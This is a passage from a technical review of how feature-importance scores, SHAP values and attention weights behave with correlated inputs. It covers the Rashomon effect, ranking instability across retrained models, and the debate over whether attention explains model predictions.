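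Observational Shapley importance, computed on explained variance, also gives 17 and 8 here, but the methods can differ in practice. When the target was $5\cos X_1 + 5\cos X_2$ plus noise, DFI was the only method tested whose scores added up to roughly the right total. Shapley importances add up to that total by definition, so their shortfall must have come from estimation error rather than a different definition of importance. DFI was also faster than the sampled Shapley values. In a simulation with complicated interactions, it ranked the features correctly, but its scores were somewhat too low.

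Du and colleagues also applied DFI to 611 HIV samples with 832 features, to study what makes the virus resistant to an antibody called VRC01. Features related to the antibody's binding site and to sugar molecules attached to the virus scored highest. An earlier analysis with a different measure of importance had identified the same biology. This agreement supports the broad finding, but it can't confirm how DFI divides credit among correlated features, because the two analyses measured different things.

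DFI scores depend on how the method makes the features independent. For the two exact copies, Du and colleagues' worked example implies a score of 1 each if $Z_1$ is the shared value and $Z_2$ is unrelated noise. Their formula for normally distributed features, which treats the two copies symmetrically, gives 0.5 each. Both approaches score the copies equally, but they could rank a copied feature differently against an uncopied one. Du and colleagues describe DFI as a family of measures and say that users should report their settings.

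### When two scores disagree

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, treat the spreading of credit among correlated features as a distortion and reweight the training rows to reduce it. In their opening example, the target is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and the table also contains three features that don't affect the target. Each of these has a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. A random forest's built-in importance scores ranked all three above $X_1$ and $X_2$.

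Whether the forest's ranking is wrong depends on what the analyst needs it for. $X_1$ and $X_2$ together explain a variance of 3. Alone, $X_1$ explains 2.25 of it, but each of the three outsiders explains 2.56, because it correlates well with both parts of the sum. An outsider is therefore the best choice for an analyst who can keep only one column, but the ranking is badly misleading for an analyst who wants to know what generated the target.

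Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not benchmark importance methods against each other unless they target the same notion of importance. The same applies to attention. If attention ranks deposits above income and permutation importance does the reverse, the disagreement doesn't show that either ranking is wrong until the analyst has said what the ranking is for.

In the FT-Transformer test, the attention ranking agreed well with permutation importance on California house prices, but permutation importance is only one measure, and it breaks correlations between features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares rankings that break correlations with rankings that respect them, using random forests on several real tables. On an insurance table, the two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.8 (1 means the same order). On the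 California house prices, the correlation was only 0.47 to 0.58. The largest changes on this and other tables involved strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude. The FT-Transformer's attention ranking might therefore have agreed much less well, or better, with a different importance measure.

An analyst can use TabPFN to estimate more than one kind of importance by computing each separately. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave TabPFN-3 simulated regression tables in which some features were proxies: they correlated with a feature in the target's formula but were not in the formula themselves. A proxy should have positive single-feature importance and zero removal importance. The researchers estimated both by running the model on different sets of columns, without using its attention weights.

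For single-feature importance with a nonlinear target, TabPFN-3 identified 94% of the relevant features on average, compared with 77% to 85% for three methods based on boosted decision trees. Some of this advantage may come from the setup, which reused the trees' settings from the full table even when only one column was left. For removal importance, the methods' results were closer. In one difficult setting, with 50 features, correlations of 0.9 and a target made only of interactions, TabPFN-3 identified about 67% of the relevant features and the trees 75%.

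### What an attention weight could estimate

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so they can't equal the removal scores of 0 and 0 or the single-feature scores of 1 and 1. At best, they could rank the features as one of these measures does, or match a measure that divides a fixed total, as Shapley values do.

Attention weights match a Shapley measure exactly in one special case. Suppose a single head always gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.7 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.3, each token's value vector is just the feature's value, and the head's output is the prediction. The head then computes $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, and its weights are the interventional Shapley shares. The match fails if the value vectors have different scales, or if the weights change with the inputs, since changing $x_1$ would then also change how much of $x_2$ reaches the output. TabPFN also has many heads and layers, with a residual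 path around each of them. Its attention weights could still be a rough guide to what the model uses, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

Attention might instead reflect a property of the data, namely how predictive each feature is on its own. In the earlier example with eight copies of A, softmax gave A, B and every copy the same attention and each random feature much less. If A and B are equally predictive on their own, this matches the ranking by single-feature importance. The two rankings would differ for features that matter only in combination, like the two coins, because a network that needs both coins has to attend to them even though each is useless alone.

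If the network lowers the logits of A and its copies to compensate for their number, the nine A tokens together get as much attention as B, which matches how observational Shapley importance would divide the credit. So the same attention mechanism can produce weights that resemble either measure, depending on whether the network compensates for copies. An analyst can't tell whether it does from one attention map, but could add copies of a column and see whether the attention on the other columns falls.

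Hu and Ghelichi's results look more like the case without compensation, since related features took a growing share of the attention as their number rose. But few of the last-layer weights that Hu and Ghelichi measured can affect the prediction.

Attention weights cannot estimate causal importance from the two-copy data, because they are computed only from those data, which are compatible with several causal explanations. Even an exact account of how a model combines income and deposits would not show whether raising a borrower's income would prevent a default.

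## Why equally accurate models can rank correlated features differently

Suppose the lender settles on one measure of importance, such as SHAP, and retrains the model a month later. The new model predicts defaults as well as the old one but ranks deposits above income, reversing the old order. This can happen even if neither model is faulty. The training loss depends only on a model's predictions, and when inputs are correlated, many models can make nearly the same predictions while relying on the inputs differently. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's ranking is the only one the data support. Each step of this argument has exceptions, some of which matter for TabPFN.

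### How much freedom correlation leaves

Take two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and suppose the best linear model gives each a coefficient of 0.5. Moving an amount $\delta$ from one coefficient to the other changes every prediction by $\delta(x_1 - x_2)$, so the expected squared error rises by

$$2\delta^2(1 - \rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.98$, changing the coefficients to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the error by only 0.0016. If the features were independent, the same change would raise it by 0.08.

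An analyst also has only a sample of the data. With $n$ rows and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two least-squares coefficients has a variance of about $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$. For 1,000 rows, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.98$, the standard deviation is 0.32. Even if the true coefficients were 0.6 and 0.4, least squares would give the wrong feature the larger coefficient in about a quarter of all samples.

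Some highly correlated features can't replace each other without a loss of accuracy. In the earlier household example, income and spending had a correlation of 0.995, but a model that used income in place of spending would have done no better than guessing.

### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The term comes from *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), which contrasted analysts who assume a particular random process generated their data with analysts who treat the process as unknown. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), the effect was one of Breiman's key arguments against assuming a known process. If many models fit equally well, the analyst can't tell which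 one generated the data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a measure of importance. They define the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of a reference model's:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f : \mathbb{E}L(f) \leq \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}$$

For each model in the set, they divide its loss after shuffling a feature by its ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature. They report the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the set, which they call model class reliance.

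In the linear example, let the noise have variance 1 and consider only models whose two coefficients sum to 1. If we accept models with a loss up to 1% above the best, we accept every split of the coefficients from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Reliance on $x_1$ then ranges from 1, for a model that ignores $x_1$, to 2.96, for a model whose loss almost triples when $x_1$ is shuffled.

Researchers can use the range to study a proprietary model they cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues did this for COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, by finding the range of reliance on race and sex among models that reproduced its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relied on those features as much as COMPAS did. In 2018 they described computing the range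 for neural networks as an open problem.

### Which of these models training finds

Training may be more likely to produce some equally accurate models than others. The training loss often includes a term that doesn't depend on the predictions. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. If the coefficients of two exact copies of a feature must sum to 1, this penalty is smallest at 0.5 and 0.5, so ridge regression has one solution and ranks the copies equally. The Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients instead. That sum is 1 for 0.5 and 0.5, for 0.7 and 0.3, and for 1 and 0, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them.

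Without a penalty, the ranking of identical features can depend on their starting coefficients. As in the earlier linear model with ten identical features, gradient descent gives the coefficients of exact copies the same update at every step, so the difference between them never changes. For example, two coefficients that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4. A random start therefore produces a random ranking, although a ridge penalty would shrink the difference at every step.

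Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, also depends on its early steps because it builds decision trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. If the first tree splits on income, it accounts for much of what deposits could also have predicted, so later trees gain less from splitting on deposits. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) identifies this as one cause of unstable SHAP values. In its tests, a single large boosted model had the least reproducible SHAP values of any method.

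Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) calculate in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, under idealised conditions, the feature that boosting picks first becomes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as its correlated partner, or 5.3 times at $\rho = 0.9$. In their simulations, the first feature received only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as its partner, depending on the depth of the trees. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the shares of two equally useful features even out as trees are added.

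Even when training has a single solution, that solution can depend on a setting the analyst chose. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions with a ridge penalty to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Each penalty strength has one best model per split. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 splits for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly penalised models and in 87 for the weakly penalised ones.

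By contrast, when Bensmail retrained boosted trees on the same data and changed only the random seed, most of the models produced the same explanation. Equally accurate models can therefore rank features differently, but retraining doesn't always reveal this.

### No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues ask what a ranking can achieve when equally good models do disagree. They define three properties:

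- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order some pair of features oppositely. Suppose one model's attributions put income above deposits and another's put deposits above income. A complete ranking must put one above the other, so suppose it puts income first. If it is stable, it also puts income first for the model whose attributions favour deposits, so it isn't faithful to that model. The same argument works if the ranking puts deposits first.

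Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and describe it as deliberately simple. The proof assumes that models disagree in their rankings, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. It also takes the attributions as given, so a ranking can count as faithful by matching SHAP values or any other score, even one that poorly describes what the model computes.

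Some equally accurate models must disagree when two features are interchangeable in the data. Suppose that swapping income and deposits would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model ranks income first, feeding it the two columns in swapped positions gives a model that has the same expected loss but ranks deposits first. If the training procedure also treats the columns alike, it is equally likely to produce either ranking.

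Real columns are rarely symmetric. If the difference between two features' attributions has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across retrained models, and is roughly normal, a retrained model reverses their usual order with probability

$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ of 0.15 gives 44%, while a ratio of 2 gives 2.3%.

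Caraker and colleagues go further and claim that a standard training pipeline can avoid the impossibility result only if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the algorithm favors some features by design. This claim is too strong because their argument also requires the two features to be interchangeable in the data, which a correlation above zero doesn't guarantee.

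People who need an explanation can choose which of the three properties to give up. A rejected applicant may care only about the model used in her case, and a ranking can be both faithful to that model and complete. Someone who wants a ranking that stays the same after retraining could accept ties between correlated features. Averaging over many models leads to such ties when the features are interchangeable.

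### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues' clearest example uses a breast-cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features. They trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds and ranked the features by SHAP. Two measurements of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important.

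However, each seed in these runs also produced a new split into training and test rows, so the models learned from different data and SHAP explained them on different data. When Caraker and colleagues fixed both sets of rows and varied only the seed, the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 to 102, out of 435. Most of the instability remained, but the 48% comes from the runs with changing splits and may overstate the effect of the seed alone.

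They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each and explaining all 20 on the same rows. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. A dataset counts if it has one such pair, even if both features are unimportant, so the top feature did not necessarily change in all 52. Datasets with more features also have many more pairs that could qualify. Such a pair appeared in 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 40 of the 43 others.

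Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because testing only 20 models will miss many borderline pairs. But such a small sample can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. By their calculation, a pair that only 5% of models would reverse still passes the instability threshold 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs, all independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would pass.

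In the Lending Club test of 32,581 loans, by contrast, none of the rankings was unstable, even though three pairs of features had correlations between 0.5 and 0.86. The most correlated pair was the borrower's age and the length of their credit history, and age contributed about three times as much as credit history length. Correlated features must also be similarly important for their order to become unreliable.

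The table shows how the two conditions interact in a simulation. Each entry is the flip rate, in percent, for two features with a given correlation and a given difference in their effects on the target.

| Correlation | No difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 53 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 52 | 44 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
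| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

The more correlated the features are, the larger the difference has to be before retrained models agree on their ranking. The exact thresholds are uncertain because another run in the same paper, with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, had a flip rate of zero instead of 48%.

In the experiment closest to the lender's problem, Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications. Five features were correlated parts of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and three were unrelated. They trained 25 XGBoost models and looked at the feature that SHAP identified as the main reason for each refusal. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, that reason depended on which model was used. If this figure includes applicants for whom only one of the 25 models gave a different reason, two particular models would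 differ less often.

The result also depends heavily on the simulated data. The income features had a correlation of 0.7, but in a separate example with income and debt-to-income ratio, none of the reasons changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. Some changes would also matter less to the applicant than others. If the reason switches from salary to bonus, she still learns that her income was too low.

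### Neural networks and molecular data

Neural networks start from random parameters, a source of variation that boosted trees lack. When Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the breast-cancer data, 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. SHAP also uses random sampling, so they measured its effect by explaining one fixed network 20 times. Only 11% of pairs flipped that often, and 4% when SHAP had more rows to sample from. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the networks.

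Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, found similar variation in biology, where researchers use such rankings to pick molecules for further study. They trained networks to distinguish influenza-infected lung cells from uninfected ones using measurements of proteins, lipids and metabolites (small molecules such as sugars). The runs differed in their random starting parameters and in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Some molecules that ranked near the top in one run ranked below the middle in another.

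In the two-class task, the networks separated infected from uninfected samples perfectly in every run, with an AUC of 1. But the dataset had only 60 samples, and the researchers held out a quarter of them for testing. Models that differ considerably could all score perfectly on about 15 samples. The selected molecules were still very informative, since random forests trained on only the top 10% of features from each network had an average AUC between 0.98 and 1.

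Claborne and colleagues also tested whether the rankings differed only because the networks swapped molecules that have the same function. They matched the ranked molecules to standard descriptions of biological function and compared the top ten functions across runs. These tended to differ too, so the instability seems to go beyond swaps within one biological pathway. Correlation could still be the cause, because an infection can change many pathways at once and so make molecules with different functions rise and fall together.

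### Attention across versions of DistilBERT

Attention weights can differ even between models that rely on their inputs in exactly the same way. Suppose two models are identical, except that the second has half the attention weight on income, a value vector for income that is twice as large, and the weight taken from income moved to a token whose value vector is zero. The attention head's output is the same in both models for every possible input.

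Caraker and colleagues tested attention in DistilBERT, a small language model. They averaged the attention each token received over all heads and layers, then compared neighbouring tokens in ten sentences. When they fine-tuned the model on film reviews with five different seeds, 14.5% of neighbouring pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Training for three passes through the data instead of one gave the same percentage. With only five models, one that ranks a pair differently from the rest is enough to push that pair's flip rate above 10%. The full ranking of tokens in each sentence was very similar across seeds, with an average rank correlation of about 0.96.

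Caraker and colleagues also made ten versions of DistilBERT by adding random noise to its attention parameters. The share of unstable pairs rose to 88%, and the average rank correlation fell to 0.64. They describe this result as representing the full Rashomon set, but a model belongs in that set only if it predicts nearly as well as the best one. The noise was around 20 times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, so it could easily have damaged the model, and they report no accuracy for the noisy versions. The result therefore shows that attention is sensitive to noise in the parameters, but not that equally accurate models rank features differently.

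Neither test shows that correlation causes the flips. Caraker and colleagues suggest that neighbouring words carry overlapping information, as "very" and "good" both convey the strength of a sentiment. But one of their unstable pairs is "not" and "bad", and neither word can replace the other. A better test would compare pairs of words that carry the same information with pairs that don't.

The paper describes the result as preliminary evidence and says that it doesn't formally extend the theorem to attention, which "would require different axioms and definitions". The short proof would apply to any score, including attention, as long as two equally good models rank a pair of tokens in opposite orders. An argument that correlated tokens produce such models is still missing, as is a reason to think that the attention ranking reflects what each model computes.

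### What retraining means for TabPFN

A lender who uses TabPFN doesn't train it, so they can't change the training seed. The nearest equivalent to retraining is supplying different labelled rows, for example after another month of loans. Caraker and colleagues tested the effect of different rows on XGBoost by fixing the seed and training each of 50 models on a different 80% of the breast-cancer training data. This made 45 pairs of features unstable, compared with 67 when the rows stayed the same and the algorithm's random sampling varied. New rows could similarly change TabPFN's attention and SHAP values, though the effect might be larger or smaller than in XGBoost.

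Even with the same rows, TabPFN's random column vectors, or the column orders in its default passes, could determine which of two nearly identical columns ranks higher.

SHAP adds its own variation to feature rankings. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained fixed models repeatedly, each time with a new random sample of 100 rows to fill in the hidden features. For an FT-Transformer trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons, even for the same borrower and prediction. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than SHAP's sampling on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones. They didn't test TabPFN, but their results show that fixed parameters don't guarantee a fixed SHAP ranking.

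If an analyst fixes the rows, the release of TabPFN and every random choice, the ranking will be the same each time. XGBoost is also stable when it uses every row and column for every tree. In the breast-cancer test, 50 seeds then gave 50 identical rankings. Caraker and colleagues treat such pipelines as an exception to their theorem, because there is only one model for the ranking to be faithful to. But we can learn little about the data from this kind of stability. Everyone who uses a given release of TabPFN shares the result of one pre-training run, and another run might have produced a network that predicts equally well but ranks income and deposits in the opposite order.

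Separately pre-trained TabPFN networks may disagree less than separately trained FT-Transformers. An FT-Transformer's column vectors start at random, so the model can end up weighting income more heavily than deposits by chance. TabPFN's pre-training tables have no fixed income column, so the network can't have learned to weight income as such more heavily. Two pre-trained networks could still respond differently to small differences between the columns' values. Testing this would require pre-training several networks with different seeds, checking that they predict equally well, and comparing their rankings on the same tables.

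## What tests of attention as an explanation have found

If two retrained models rank income and deposits in opposite orders, each ranking could still describe its own model correctly. In 2019, language researchers began to test the separate question of whether attention correctly describes even a single model. They mostly used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and produce an internal vector at each word. A single attention layer then averages those vectors, and the network computes its prediction from the average.

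### Agreement with other measures

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared the attention on each word with two other scores. The gradient score measures how fast the prediction changes with the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The table gives Kendall correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both scores rank the words in the same order. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes. The averaging model processes each word separately before attention, so no word's vector contains information about its neighbours.

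| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

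In the LSTMs, gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed more with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither score is a ground truth.

Leave-one-out scores are especially doubtful when a text is repetitive. Like removal importance, they can be zero for both "awful" and "terrible" if a review contains both words. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem for redundant parts of a network. Attention could therefore differ from leave-one-out scores on such a text and still accurately reflect the model.

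### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights in trained models without changing anything else. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the predicted probability by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They found many such cases in every dataset, even where one word had a high weight originally.

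Redundant words make alternative attention maps easy to find, but such maps can exist without them. In a yes-or-no classifier of this kind, each word's vector contributes a single number to the score. Suppose three words contribute 2, 1 and 0. Putting all the weight on the second word gives a score of 1, and so does putting half on each of the others, even though no two words contribute the same number. An average IMDb review has 179 words. Its weights must sum to one and produce the same score, which leaves 177 independent ways to change them, so almost any long text will have alternative maps.

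The diabetes notes were a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words reliably indicate the disease. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same result. A note without any sign of diabetes may contain nothing worth attending to, but the softmax weights must still sum to one. That would make the weights arbitrary even without redundancy.

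### Erasing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recomputed the prediction. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Their models predicted the topics of questions and the star ratings of reviews, and many of the models applied attention to whole sentences. Erasing the highest weight usually had the larger effect. But in the main type of model, in 84% to 90% of cases, neither erasure changed the predicted class.

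Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. Rescaling the remaining weights makes redundancy more likely to hide an input's importance. In the earlier example with eight copies of A, erasing one copy and rescaling lowers the group's total weight only from 87.4% to 86.0%. An analyst might conclude that A hardly matters, although the head's output depends mostly on the information in A. To tell an unimportant input from a redundant one, the analyst has to erase the whole group.

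They then erased several items, working down the attention ranking until the predicted class changed, and repeated this with a ranking by gradient, which is how fast the model's confidence changes with each attention weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the final attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

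Redundancy may also explain some of the advantage of ranking by gradient rather than by attention. The gradient for an attention weight depends on the content of the item it multiplies, so two exact copies have the same gradient and are adjacent in the gradient ranking. If attention is divided unevenly between them, they can be far apart in the attention ranking, and the second copy keeps the prediction unchanged until the analyst removes it too.

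### Must the alternative come from a trained model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to Jain and Wallace. The first was that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, although the rest of the network had been trained with the original ones, so they had not shown that a trained model would produce the new weights. The second was that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation, so the existence of other weights doesn't make the original ones wrong.

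"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed learned attention weights. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. If a model predicts as well without learned weights, it's not surprising that an experimenter can rearrange them without changing its predictions much.

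They then trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending differently. For each text, the training loss was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are the new and original attention maps, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards a different map. On four datasets, they obtained models that scored about as well as the originals and had clearly different maps. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical maps to 0.69 for maps with no overlap, was between 0.41 and 0.51.

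This result partly supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that equally accurate trained models can have quite different attention maps. But such differences were harder to produce than their experiment suggested. For the same change in prediction, the trained models' maps differed less than the maps Jain and Wallace had built separately for each text.

In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the attention maps are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that reads each word on its own, with its attention weights fixed in advance. The table shows its F1 scores.

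| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the LSTM's weights do carry information about which words are predictive. It did much worse with the alternative attention maps, except on the anaemia notes.

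But this test measures something closer to single-feature importance than to faithfulness. An LSTM can carry the content of "brilliant" into the vector of the next word, "and", and attend to it there. A high weight on "and" wouldn't help a network that reads each word separately, even though the LSTM does use that vector. So the poor scores don't show that the alternative maps inaccurately describe the models they came from.

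Models can also disagree without being trained to. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds. The attention maps stayed similar on the short film reviews but varied widely on hospital notes from patients without diabetes. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, compared ten models per task that differed only in their seeds, using many of the same datasets. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Gradient scores and LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, were also unstable, so much of the instability probably comes from differences between the trained models and not from attention alone. Averaging each network's parameters over the course of training made the attention maps considerably more consistent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

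### Transformers and additive explanations

Unlike these LSTMs, a transformer has many attention layers, and its use of attention also limits what SHAP and similar methods can express. Those methods give each word one number, which people tend to read as how much the output would change without that word. This reading treats the model as additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate contributions. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without position information can't represent an additive model on texts of varying length, apart from trivial cases.

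The proof uses repeated words. Suppose each "perfect" should add 1.5 to the output, so that one, two and three occurrences give 1.5, 3 and 4.5. Repeating the whole input doesn't change what attention computes, so the transformer's output stays the same. Position information could in principle let a network count the occurrences, but when Leemann and colleagues trained standard language models such as BERT and GPT-2 on data with an additive rule, the outputs for repeated "perfect" stayed almost constant.

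This result doesn't rule out additive models for tables with a fixed set of columns. If a head gives each of $d$ columns a weight of $1/d$, a later layer can multiply the average by $d$ to recover the sum. The result matters more when the number of columns varies, for example when an analyst adds copies of a column to a table for TabPFN.

Leemann and colleagues propose describing each word with two numbers, an importance $s$ and a value $v$. Their explanation approximates the model's output, measured in log odds, by

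$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

where $t_i$ is the word at position $i$. A word can then have a high importance and almost no effect, if its value is close to the average of the others. When they removed up to ten words from a text, this model predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method.

The two numbers also measured different things. On film reviews, the rank correlation with word scores from a simple word-count model was 0.64 for the values and 0.34 for the importances. Every occurrence of a word has the same two numbers, so the explanation doesn't depend on how the network divides attention among repetitions of that word, but synonyms still get separate scores.

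### Removing the part of attention that has no effect

Another response to the dispute is to subtract the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. Let $T$ be a matrix whose row $t_i$ is the value vector of token $i$ after the head's final linear step, so that a query with weights $a$ produces the output $aT$. Any part of $a$ that contributes nothing to $aT$ has no effect on the rest of the network. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) subtracts this part and calls the remainder effective attention. In the language model it examines, this removes most of the attention on the marker that separates sentences.

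*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) shows that no invisible part exists when the tokens don't outnumber the entries in a value vector. The result assumes that $T$ has full rank, an assumption that fails when two tokens have identical value vectors. Exact copies can therefore divide attention arbitrarily even in a very short input.

Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose "efficient attention" to fix this. Their method amounts to a linear regression: predict the attention weights from the value vectors, and keep the fitted values

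$$\hat{a}_i = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot t_i$$

The residuals have no effect on the output, so the fitted weights produce the same output as the original weights. The fitted weights also sum to one, because the regression has an intercept.

This does determine how weight is divided between exact copies, because tokens with equal value vectors have the same $t_i$ and so must get the same fitted weight. Suppose income and deposits both have the value vector (3, 0), loan amount has (0, 2) and branch code has (1, 1).

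| | Income | Deposits | Loan amount | Branch code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Efficient attention | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Income no longer has an arbitrary lead over deposits. But loan amount now ties with income, even though the information in income has twice as much weight in total. An analyst still needs to know which columns form a group and add up their weights.

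The method also doesn't help with near copies when the value vectors have enough entries and none is an exact combination of the others. The regression then fits the original weights perfectly, and Naim and Asher prove that efficient attention equals ordinary attention. Income and deposits would keep their weights of 0.59 and 0.01 even if their value vectors differed only in the sixth decimal place. This is a serious limitation because most correlated columns in real tables are near copies.

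Naim and Asher's argument that the fitted weights can't be negative also fails. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3 and the attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the fitted weights are 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Both sets give an output of 1.03. The middle token's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.33 because the regression finds the most even weights that produce the output. This helps explain why Naim and Asher found that efficient attention is often close to uniform.

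They tested the method on film reviews and news with the kind of LSTM-based models that Wiegreffe and Pinter used. Replacing the weights with efficient ones left the predictions almost unchanged, as the mathematics requires. The efficient map is guaranteed to be unique only within one model and for a given attention output. A retrained model has different value vectors, so its efficient attention can differ even if it makes the same predictions.

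### Tests on medical data

Medical researchers often use attention on measurements that are likely to be correlated, such as a patient's heart rate in successive hours. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM, each from different random starting parameters, to predict death and classify patients by severity of illness. For the same patient, the attention weights varied significantly between versions, which did not consistently focus on the same measurements at the same times.

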